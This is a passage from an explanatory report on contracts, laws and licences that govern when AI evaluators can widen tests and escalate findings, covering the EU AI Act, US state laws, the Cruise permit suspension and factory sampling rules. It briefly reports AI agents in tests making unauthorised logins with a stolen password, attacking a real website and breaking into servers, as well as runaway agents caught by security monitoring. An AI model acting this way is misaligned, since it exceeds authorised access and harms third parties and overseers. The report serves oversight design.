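In *Declare and Justify*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go much further than Apollo. They argue that if regulation is to rely on evaluations, developers should have to state and justify the assumptions behind them. Two examples are that the testers have drawn out a model's best performance and that an artificial test task is a fair stand-in for the real danger. They also argue that development should halt if an evaluation shows unacceptable danger or if the developer can't adequately justify the assumptions.

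In the invented test, the developer replied on day 13 that it suspected a fault in the set-up. In an ordinary evaluation, that reply helps the developer because it casts doubt on a bad result. Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, it could hurt the developer, because an evaluation with a faulty set-up can't support a claim of safety either. The developer would then have good reason to help find out what had gone wrong.

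Barnett and Thiergart also think many of the assumptions can't be well justified at present, so their rule, applied literally, would stop frontier development now, whatever any evaluator found. They may regard that as the right outcome, but no developer would agree to it in a contract, so only a law could impose it. A milder version might work in an agreement. If the developer blamed the set-up for a result, it would pay to repeat the test with a corrected set-up, and neither side would cite the first result until the repeat was finished.

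### Who hears about a finding

Charnock and colleagues describe four possible escalation arrangements. In the first, the evaluator tells the developer without following a set procedure. In the second, the findings go to a designated senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is formally accountable for the response. The third adds an independent oversight body, usually the board, for serious or unresolved concerns. The fourth lets the evaluator send a largely unredacted report to a government body in cases such as a potential legal violation or an imminent threat to safety.

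For now they recommend escalating concerns first to the senior employee, then to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Escalation to government would come later, for particularly serious concerns that the board had failed to resolve. The agreement would name the government body, the threshold for escalating to it, and the information that must stay secret even then. They expect government escalation to be hard to establish while the scheme is voluntary.

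The developer would also have to publish the recommendations it accepts, a plan and timeline for carrying them out, its reasons for declining the others, and periodic updates. This duty is modest, but it may make recommendations harder to ignore, because the developer would have to explain publicly why it declined them.

Charnock and colleagues specify whom an evaluator should contact, but not what should trigger escalation. In a footnote, they call the choice of criteria for escalation "an important design question, but one we do not examine here". They also don't set response times for the senior employee or the board.

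They do provide for cases where the route fails. Individual evaluators should be able to report serious risks or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer, and confidentiality clauses should make an exception for this. Including the employer is sensible, because an evaluation firm that depends on a developer's goodwill might also prefer a worried employee to keep quiet.

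### Looking backwards after a failure

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's proposed approach to incidents involves examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. The agreed scope of METR's Hugging Face investigation did not include studying training conditions.

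SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for companies that buy AI security tests, places the duty on the evaluator instead. It is based on a case involving Irregular, the firm whose open internet connection contributed to Anthropic's three break-ins. OpenAI disclosed a similar event in a test with Irregular, in which a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website and the model attacked the real one. Irregular later traced the events its customers had disclosed to the same issue in a single test scenario.

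The commentary proposes three terms:

1. The evaluator keeps a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment, the network access that was actually in force, the permitted targets and the state of the model's safeguards.
2. If the evaluator finds a material defect in a configuration or shared service that a customer's runs passed through, it must notify that customer, even if the defect came to light in someone else's test.
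3. The customer can require the evaluator to work out which of its past runs used the defective configuration.

The trigger is the best drafted in these proposals because it is narrow and depends on a fact about the set-up, so no one has to judge how dangerous a model is. Under the second term, Irregular would have had to alert each affected customer once it understood the defect, whichever company had noticed a problem first. The third term would have made some of the later searching easier, since finding every run with an open connection takes much less work than reading hundreds of thousands of transcripts, but it wouldn't have revealed break-ins with a different cause.

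This duty also helps evaluators recheck old results, a use the commentary doesn't discuss. A defect in the set-up can make a result too alarming or too reassuring. AISI learned after its July runs, for example, that some agents had wrongly believed their tasks were impossible. An evaluator that has to identify the affected runs can repeat them, including those that had seemed to go well.

### Which evaluators can use these rights

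A right to expand a test is of little use if the evaluator is reluctant to exercise it. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has therefore set minimum conditions for embedded assessments. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

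Some existing arrangements already make these conditions harder to meet. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, already its business partner, directly for its evaluation work. Thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator that might receive such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer. Neither case shows that anyone has softened a finding. The main risk is that such an evaluator would choose not to take ten more days of the client's time to investigate one odd login.

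Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. For the whole field, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Standard terms would particularly help with test expansion, because if every evaluator's contract contained the same trigger for expanding tests, no evaluator would lose work by insisting on it.

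### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Default | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Listed changes and incidents | Developer and evaluator together | Developer grants extra access unless it has a specific reason to refuse | Senior employee oversees the response; board takes serious or unresolved concerns; developer publishes its plan |
| Brundage and colleagues | Major changes, serious incidents, or issues that emerge during an audit | Auditor adjusts the scope | Findings lapse when their assumptions fail | New review; full report to the board and executives |
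| Apollo Research | Evidence against one of the developer's claims | Evaluator verifies or falsifies the claim | Developer needs all four claims to continue safely | Public report on the claims |
| Barnett and Thiergart | Unacceptable danger, or an assumption without adequate justification | Regulation | Doubt counts against the developer | Development halts |
| SC Media | Material defect in the test environment | Evaluator identifies the defect and must give notice | Notice is due whoever's test revealed the defect | Evaluator identifies the affected past runs |

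An evaluator could combine several of these proposals. Apollo's claims would provide a clear trigger for expanding the tests, Charnock and colleagues' rule would require the developer to explain a refusal, and the lapse of old findings would penalize a developer that refused anyway. The parties would still have to write their own deadlines and cap on costs.

### Triggers that only the developer can see

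Charnock and colleagues concede that only the developer would be able to see many of their triggers. A developer might fail to report one, or persuade itself that an incident wasn't serious enough to report. It also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Anthropic, for example, didn't discover its January break-in until August.

Continuous access solves much of this, because evaluators at the company can see the incident channel. For shorter engagements, the parties can choose triggers that outsiders can observe, such as a product launch or a newly published attack on safeguards. They can also make concealment risky. Apollo Research proposes assessing whole training runs, including how the developer responded to warning signs. If a developer hides five incidents in a year and an evaluator later examines a random tenth of its incident records, the evaluator has about a 41% chance of finding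 at least one of the five. A company that cares about its reputation might well decide that reporting incidents is safer.

This doesn't help with incidents that never entered the records. To find those, the evaluator has to search the raw transcripts, as Anthropic eventually did, and few evaluators could do that without the developer's computers.

### Serious enough for whom?

The threshold "serious or unresolved" is vague, which tends to favour whoever would rather do nothing. The engineer responsible for a monitor may sincerely consider a flaw minor when an outsider would take it straight to the board. If the evaluator alone decides what to escalate, it could escalate too much, and a board that receives forty urgent warnings in a quarter will soon stop reading them carefully.

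The tiered route limits this problem, because every finding reaches the senior employee and the threshold affects only the next step. The parties could also define "unresolved" with a deadline. For example, any recommendation without an accepted plan after 30 days could go to the board automatically, so the evaluator wouldn't have to accuse anyone. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator whose contract has ended may not know whether the developer fixed the problem. The deadline would therefore have to rely on the developer's published updates.

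"Serious" is hard to define this way. Workable substitutes include a failed claim or a measured rate above an agreed limit, but neither would cover a finding that nobody had listed. As with test expansion, the evaluator therefore probably needs a limited right to use its judgement, perhaps one or two direct reports to the board in each engagement. A small allowance would encourage the evaluator to save these reports for findings that warrant them.

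### Boards that can't or won't act

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that escalation to an oversight body helps only if the body is independent and can compel the company to act. A board may depend on management to understand a technical finding, and its members may share management's worry about the launch date. If the board hears the finding and takes no action, the evaluator has nowhere further to escalate it.

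Even so, telling a weak board has some value, because no director can later say that nobody told them. That may matter a good deal if the model causes harm and someone sues. Brundage and colleagues would send boards and executives the full audit report without redactions, so directors would at least not have to rely on management's summary. The evaluator can improve its chances by asking, before signing, whether the body can delay a launch and whether it must reply in writing by a certain date. If the answer to both is no, the evaluator should treat publication as its real means of escalation and bargain hardest over that.

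Companies also have a reason to avoid creating written records, because the records can be used in legal proceedings. Charnock and colleagues note that once a company shares board minutes or incident reports with an evaluator, a court may be able to compel their disclosure. Some developers would respond by writing less down. Procedures for handling legal demands can reduce this worry but probably can't remove it.

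### Whether wider tests are better tests

In an NPR interview published by KPBS, Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Charnock's co-authors, says that more sources of variation affect the result as an evaluation broadens from a model to a system and then to several agents working together. "It's a mess," she says. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research adds that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. An evaluator that responds to a strange finding by examining everything at once may therefore reach a less certain conclusion, even though its report is larger.

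Expanding a test in small steps helps the evaluator identify what causes a result. In the invented test, the evaluator first repeated similar tasks with the same agent, which established that the logins were real and showed when they occurred. It could then have tried the same tasks with one thing changed, such as a different model or a server without a password file, and attributed any change in the result to that difference. This takes longer than a broad sweep, so it suits a flexible or continuous review better than a short one.

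### Terms that a developer would refuse

Nearly every strong term in these proposals makes a voluntary agreement less attractive to developers. Charnock and colleagues make this point about unannounced visits, detailed public reports and escalation to government. If evaluators insist on all three, a developer may choose a more accommodating evaluator or none. They also worry that developers who can choose the timing will commission reviews when they expect good results, so the evaluations that go ahead will give too favourable a picture.

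One possible concession is an exit clause, under which the developer could block publication of the findings but the evaluator would still disclose that the review took place, its purpose and its dates. This would give the developer limited protection, because if most reviews ended in a report, readers would draw their own conclusions about one that didn't. The clause would also hide the details that other developers need to find the same flaw in their own systems. Charnock and colleagues present it only as a concession, but ultimately want guarantees that developers can't block findings.

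There are less burdensome ways to make the terms acceptable. Template contracts would reduce legal costs, and a dedicated liaison at the company could handle requests without interrupting many engineers. Early pilots could cover a single area and expand once both sides trust the arrangement. Evaluators can also test a model while it is still training, so the tests needn't delay its release.

Developers have accepted more than many people expected. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend on access and publication, and Anthropic signed it without any law requiring it to. The known terms are much less detailed on triggers, deadlines and escalation. Developers may object more to binding themselves in advance than to being watched, or perhaps nobody pressed for more detail. One agreement, from a company whose chief executive had publicly committed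 himself to embedded evaluators, is weak evidence of what other developers would sign. Even a well-drafted contract cannot bind developers that decline every voluntary version.

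## What do laws and licences require when a test finds a problem?

The contracts described so far let a developer refuse a larger test. Under European Union law, the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems can insist on one. Evaluators that developers bring in voluntarily, such as METR and Apollo Research, don't have this power. The clearest example in the United States is California's licensing of driverless cars. The state can take a company's vehicles off the road immediately, and the company has to satisfy the state before they return.

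| Law or licence | What can start further testing | Who orders it | Access | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Too little information to judge compliance, or a large-scale risk to investigate | European Commission | Up to everything the developer's employees have, and possibly more | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
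| EU AI Act, certified high-risk systems | The certifier is not satisfied with the developer's tests | The certifier | Data sets first, the trained model as a last resort | No certificate |
| EU AI Act, systems built on the developer's own model | Doubts about compliance | The Commission's AI Office | The system, records, staff and EU premises | Fines and daily penalties |
| California driverless-car permits | Unsafe vehicles, or false safety information | Department of Motor Vehicles | Whatever the department requires before it restores a permit | The suspension continues |

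### How the Commission gets from documents to tests

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic build. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and has had the power to do so since 2 August 2026, according to its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

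Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three Commission powers designed to escalate, starting with requests for documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can request the records a developer must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request sets a deadline and mentions the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

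*Article 92* covers testing. After consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents were insufficient to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. Only the first ground depends on the documents having fallen short, so officials who suspect a systemic risk can go straight to testing. The sequence is therefore less strict than Lawfare's description suggests.

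Neither ground requires an adverse finding, so the Commission can investigate without showing that a strange result is real or arguing over whether a trigger has occurred. But no finding obliges it to investigate. If the evaluator in the invented two-week test told the AI Office about the stray login on day nine, officials could request the server's logs, prepare an evaluation, or file the message and do nothing.

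The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests access. This could save time, for example by establishing which logs exist, but it could also use up the days before a launch. Article 92 sets no limit on how long the dialogue lasts.

### Access that a contract rarely gives

The European Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Each decision that requests access must specify the tools, components, conditions and time limit. The access can include source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. This list is open-ended, and access can cover "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

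This goes well beyond the autumn's contracts, which let Anthropic withhold model architecture and let OpenAI withhold its intellectual property. Under the regulation, a trade secret affects how the Commission must handle information, but isn't listed as a reason to withhold access. The developer must also ensure that technical constraints don't materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so a developer couldn't comply by offering a connection so slow that 600 runs take a month.

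The regulation also allows the Commission to have the developer's logging switched off, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that can watch the tests may learn what the evaluators suspect and prepare an explanation, or fix only the cases they tried. Charnock and colleagues, by contrast, would have the company log everything an embedded evaluator does. In July's incidents, AISI caught its runaway agents through security monitoring, which suggests some caution about switching logs off. The Commission would need its own monitoring before it ran anything dangerous on a system that the owner could no longer monitor.

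The regulation requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so if testers looking for cyber risks found signs of deception instead, the Commission would probably have to adopt a new decision naming the new purpose and components. It could do that without the developer's consent, which is the main advantage over a contract. But the regulation doesn't set a threshold for requesting wider access, a number of extra runs or a cap on the developer's costs.

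A developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires. The Commission must then consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. Under these rules, somebody with authority would have had to decide whether the developer's four days of silence in the invented test were an acceptable delay.

### Who would do the testing

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider shared owners, managers, staff and resources.

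This rule is a sensible protection against conflicts of interest, but it could exclude some of the people who know the most. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have recent agreements with developers. The rule requires the Commission to consider such contracts and does not expressly ban anyone who has one, but an evaluator that hopes to work for the Commission in 2027 has a reason to hesitate before accepting a voluntary engagement now.

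The developer may object in writing to an expert's independence or qualifications. The regulation doesn't provide for pausing the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection, so the developer can't use an objection to delay it. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

### An alert from outside the Commission

The Act also lets people outside the Commission press for an evaluation. A scientific panel advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert". The European Commission says it has recruited 60 independent experts to the panel, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* dates their appointment to 1 June 2026.

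Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can alert the AI Office if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. This is a low threshold that a single well-documented test result could plausibly meet. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons, and may include information it gathered itself.

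Winning the vote is harder, because the panel's rules on EUR-Lex require a simple majority of its members, or 31 of 60. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask for other measures. If it chooses none of these, it must close the alert. The AI Office can delay the start of the two weeks by asking for more information.

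Suppose the panel heard about the stray login on day nine and sent a complete alert the same day, though such speed is unlikely. The AI Office would have until day 23 to decide whether to act, two days after the launch due on day 21. Any testing would come even later. The alert is therefore better suited to a danger that persists after release than to a finding shortly before it.

An outside evaluator can't issue an alert. It would have to persuade panel members to take up its finding, and its confidentiality terms may forbid it from telling them. An engagement agreement could solve the confidentiality problem with a clause that names the panel and the AI Office among the bodies the evaluator may contact about a serious risk.

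If at least a third of the panel's members agree, the member leading a task can also ask the AI Office to request documents from a developer. The member must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. This resembles the Frontier Model Forum's principle of minimum information, and has the same weakness when nobody knows what the documents contain.

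### What a refusal costs

*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give it access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The same maximum applies if a developer gives misleading information or ignores a measure that the Commission has requested.

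Whether that is enough depends on what the developer stands to lose from the test. A company that expects an evaluation to keep its best model off the European market for a year might prefer to pay the fine. The Commission also can't fine it quickly, because it must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine afterwards.

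The Commission can do more than impose fines. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the July regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. A developer that refuses access shortly before a launch may therefore face a blocked launch as well as a fine.

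Interim measures require an initial finding that the developer has infringed the Act, so an alarming test result is not enough by itself. The developer of the invented agent might have assessed its risks carefully and still missed the stolen password. But developers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a developer that learned of nine unauthorised logins and launched anyway would find it much harder to show that it had met this duty.

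The Commission can also reopen a closed case. The grounds include a significant change in the model's systemic risks, a failed remedy, and a decision based on incomplete or misleading information. This resembles the proposal by Brundage and colleagues that an audit finding should lapse when its assumptions fail, although the Commission has to choose to reopen the case.

### What the Code of Practice adds

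The Commission uses its powers when it decides to step in. A voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, covers the routine work, and the European Commission says most developers of the most advanced models have signed it. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk.

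Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A signatory can avoid this if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. Because the field has only a few dozen organisations, a signatory could plausibly cite a shortage of evaluators. If an evaluator insisted on strong terms for expanding tests, the developer might also claim that nobody suitable was available, although the AI Office could ask what had happened.

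The Code also has rules on repeating an assessment. A signatory must update its safety report on a model when something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks, such as new tools for the model or a serious incident. For its most capable models on the market, it must also update the report at least every six months. The six-month deadline is automatic, but in other cases the developer is the first to judge whether its reasoning still holds.

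Signing the Code can affect the size of a developer's fine, because the Commission must take commitments made under a code into account when it sets fines under Article 101. A developer that promised outside testing and then obstructed it would find it harder to present itself as cooperative.

### A certifier that can run its own tests

The rule closest to the ones this subject needs is in a different part of the Act, on high-risk systems. These include AI in medical devices and systems that identify people by their faces. Some of them need a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out how the body examines the system, and it can widen the examination in four ways:

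- It can demand further evidence or further tests from the developer.
- If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
- If every other reasonable means of checking has proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its parameters.
- After certification, it carries out periodic audits and can run additional tests during them.

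The certifier decides whether the developer's tests are good enough. If they aren't, the word "shall" requires the certifier to run its own, so it can't just note the weakness and sign to please its client. A developer that refuses to cooperate won't get a certificate. As in Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, doubt counts against the developer, but here it keeps only one product off the market, and the developer can carry on with its other work.

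When the developer in the invented test blamed the set-up, a notified body could have demanded a corrected test and run one itself, and waiting would only have delayed the certificate.

The certifier can have full access to the training and test data from the start, where that is relevant and necessary, but it can see the trained model's parameters only after exhausting the alternatives and explaining why they failed. Annex VII doesn't set a deadline for the developer's answer or name anyone to settle a dispute about whether another method would have worked. The Commission can request the weights of a general-purpose model without trying the alternatives first, if they are appropriate to the evaluation. The rule for certifiers protects trade secrets better but could take weeks longer.

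The procedure also requires a developer to tell the certifier about any change after certification that could affect compliance. The certifier then decides whether the system needs a new assessment. An applicant must also declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body. This makes it harder to hire several certifiers and keep the most lenient one, which Brundage and colleagues also want to prevent in frontier audits.

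Annex VII has two large limits as a model for frontier AI. Developers of many high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, can assess their own systems without a notified body. The rules also don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law from July 2026 (also on EUR-Lex), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For most regulated products that already need outside certification, the Omnibus applies the provisions on further tests, access to the trained model and later audits. Nobody yet knows how often certifiers will use these provisions, or how they will interpret "all other reasonable means".

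### Inspectors at the door

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over some finished AI systems. These powers cover systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model, with exceptions for regulated products and some public uses. They also cover AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

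For these systems, the AI Office can order a company to provide access and explanations. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, and question staff about the subject of the inspection. If someone obstructs them, they can call on national authorities and, if necessary, the police. Unlike Apollo's team at OpenAI, an EU inspector would not need the company to approve each conversation.

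The power applies only within the EU, though, and much of the staff and equipment behind the leading models is in the United States. Regulators could still order the company to provide access or records, but an inspector couldn't enter its San Francisco offices to ask who switched off a monitor.

The AI Office can also order a company to keep data and documents. An early order might keep a model available for questioning after an incident. METR had no such access in the Hugging Face case. However, it is unclear whether a copy of a model counts as "data".

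Refusing becomes more expensive with time. The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company submits to an inspection or answers a binding request. For the invented company with €10 billion a year, that is up to about €1.4 million a day. At that rate, the total would take about seven months to reach the €300 million maximum for refusing the Commission access to a model. But a penalty that grows each day suits the most common form of refusal, which is to avoid giving an answer. Contracts could similarly extend the access period by one day for every day the developer is late.

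### American laws and the White House accord

The American state measures focus on reporting, audits and auditors. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office said that large developers would have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. This escalation rule has a clear deadline and a named recipient, but the developer decides whether an incident has occurred, and the duty to report does not itself require further testing.

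Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An annual audit is easy to enforce because it is due on a fixed schedule, but the duty to hold one doesn't by itself settle what an auditor should do about a bad result. An auditor that finds an unexplained login in March might have to leave it until the following year, unless something else gives it more time or more records. The audit contract would have to cover this, which brings back the bargaining problem, except that the developer can no longer refuse to be audited.

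Two California bills from 2025 focus on auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. A developer that refused its certifier another test would presumably have risked losing both the certificate and the defence. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. That could discourage auditors from ignoring a bad result, but it wouldn't by itself give them access to a developer's records. The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so evaluators can't rely on it yet.

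The White House accord of September 2026, which Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed, requires less than any of these laws. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The last two could form a decent escalation route if the auditor had the right to report directly to the committee. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that refused its auditor's request for more tests would face embarrassment at most.

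### California and the Cruise suspension

California has had to deal with a dangerous autonomous system that was already in use. Companies need one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one, and a third to deploy them to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission separately licenses passenger services.

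In August 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed. This graduated response reduced the danger and still allowed both sides to learn from the remaining cars.

On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

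Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV said the video it saw there ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging later from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted playback. The firm also reported that the employees had not mentioned the dragging, relying on the video to show it.

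On 24 October, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could still gather evidence about its software.

The misrepresentation ground is worth copying into evaluation agreements. It gives a company a reason to volunteer bad news, because Cruise could lose its permits for hiding the dragging even if the DMV thought the crash itself was excusable. The dispute over the video also suggests that, after a serious incident, the developer should hand over a complete copy of the record with a written summary of the worst part. If the developer only plays the record in a meeting, the two sides may later disagree about what they saw.

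The suspension had no fixed end. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps and said it would restore the permits only after the company had completed them to the department's satisfaction. This made Cruise responsible for further testing, and Cruise knew its own software best and had the most to gain from finishing quickly. But under this kind of arrangement a company can't easily know how much evidence will be enough, and a regulator that fears blame for the next crash has little reason to specify an amount.

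Other agencies added penalties and conditions. Cruise agreed to pay the Public Utilities Commission $112,500. In September 2024, it agreed to pay the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging. The settlement also required Cruise to produce a plan to improve its reporting and regularly give the agency information about its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the right to operate cost far more, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

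The system now has more steps between doing nothing and a full suspension. Since July 2026, a 2024 state law, AB 1777, has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices give the DMV a record of smaller failures that a company might not think worth reporting. The department also proposed rules in 2025 that would let it restrict a company's fleet size, routes or speed without suspending its permit. A regulator whose only penalty is severe may hesitate to use it on an ambiguous finding, and a company that expects that penalty has more reason to dispute what the video showed.

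## How do other industries decide when to widen an inspection?

For decades, factory inspectors, auditors and nuclear regulators have had written rules for when to widen an inspection. AI researchers already draw on these and similar fields. Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses to show that inspectors can work on site, and Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from accounting and computer security about independence and professional standards. The rules for widening an inspection are at least as useful as these lessons to someone drafting an evaluation contract.

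Some parts of these rules would work in AI as they stand. Others rely on a legal mandate, a severity scale that everyone accepts, or a long series of similar items to inspect. AI evaluators mostly lack all three, although EU law now gives regulators a mandate.

| Field | What starts a wider inspection | Response | Way back to normal | If the inspected party refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory batches | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row | A stricter pass mark | Five passes in a row | The buyer can turn the goods away |
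| Company accounts | Errors that hint at others, or that add up to nearly too much | More tests, or different ones | The auditor has enough evidence | A qualified opinion, no opinion, or resignation |
| US nuclear plants | A problem above the lowest of four grades | An extra inspection at one of three depths | Inspectors accept the repair | Orders, fines or loss of the licence |
| Nuclear safeguards | The state's information is inadequate | Extra inspections, or access to extra places | The questions are resolved | Referral to the agency's board, then the UN |
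| Penetration tests | A route to a system outside the agreed list | The tester stops and asks | Written permission, or a return to the list | The route stays untested |

### Batches from a factory

A company that buys bolts can't check every one, so an inspector takes a random sample from each batch and rejects the batch if too many in the sample are faulty. The international standard ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), has rules for making inspection stricter or more lenient as results come in.

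Inspection starts at a normal level. According to the chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, two failures in five or fewer consecutive batches trigger "tightened" inspection, and five consecutive passes end it. If five batches fail during tightened inspection, inspection stops. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a now-lapsed military standard with the same thresholds, adds that inspection may resume only after the producer has taken corrective action, and then at the tightened level.

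Suppose each batch contains 1,000 bolts, the buyer tolerates an average of 1% faulty, and the inspector samples 80 bolts per batch. Under the standard tables, a batch passes normal inspection if the sample contains at most two faulty bolts, and passes tightened inspection if it contains at most one.

| Batch | Inspection | Faulty bolts in 80 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 1 | Pass |
| 2 | Normal | 4 | Fail |
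| 3 | Normal | 0 | Pass |
| 4 | Normal | 3 | Fail, so tightened inspection begins |
| 5 | Tightened | 2 | Fail, though normal inspection would have passed it |
| 6 to 10 | Tightened | 0 or 1 each | Five passes, so normal inspection returns |
| 11 | Normal | 2 | Pass |

Tightened inspection here keeps the sample at 80 bolts but allows fewer faulty ones, so a batch with 3% faulty bolts passes about 30% of the time instead of 57%. Similarly, an AI evaluation agreement could require the developer to have stronger evidence for the same safety claim after two bad results, even if the evaluator had no extra time.

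The sample does grow under a variant called double sampling. A US Department of Agriculture regulation on food containers, published on eCFR, requires inspectors to take a second sample only if the first is inconclusive, and then to judge the two together. For the bolts, the first sample would be 50. The batch would pass with no faulty bolts and fail with three or more. With one or two, the inspector would take another 50. The evaluator on day nine of the invented two-week test was in a similar position, with one strange login that neither cleared the agent nor proved much against it. Under a double-sampling rule, both sides would already have known the size of the second sample.

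The automatic switch is the feature most worth copying. The inspector tightens the inspection even if the producer has an excellent explanation for batches 2 and 4, so nobody has to accuse the producer of anything. The count includes only the first inspection of each batch, so removing the faulty bolts and resubmitting the batch doesn't erase the failure. Similarly, a developer that patched its model and passed a retest would still have one failure on its record.

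The standard lets the parties decide who runs the scheme. Under the final draft of the current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), the "responsible authority" may be the producer, the buyer or an independent body, and a written agreement may divide the functions among them. The switching rules don't penalize a producer who refuses inspection. The producer's incentive to allow it comes from the purchase contract, because the buyer doesn't have to accept goods it can't inspect.

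This scheme suits AI poorly because it needs comparable units. ISO intends it for a continuing series of batches made by one producer using one process, but each new AI model may differ from the last in data, training and size. Even if the models were comparable, a developer that released three a year would need more than a year and a half to get five passes in a row.

The rule is a better match for the runs of a single agent. An evaluator with continuous access could treat each week's agent transcripts as a batch, examine a random sample, and start a new series whenever the model or its tools changed. But the rule suits minor misbehaviour better than break-ins. An attack on another company's servers should lead to stricter testing the first time it happens, so dangerous failures would need a separate trigger.

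### Errors in a company's accounts

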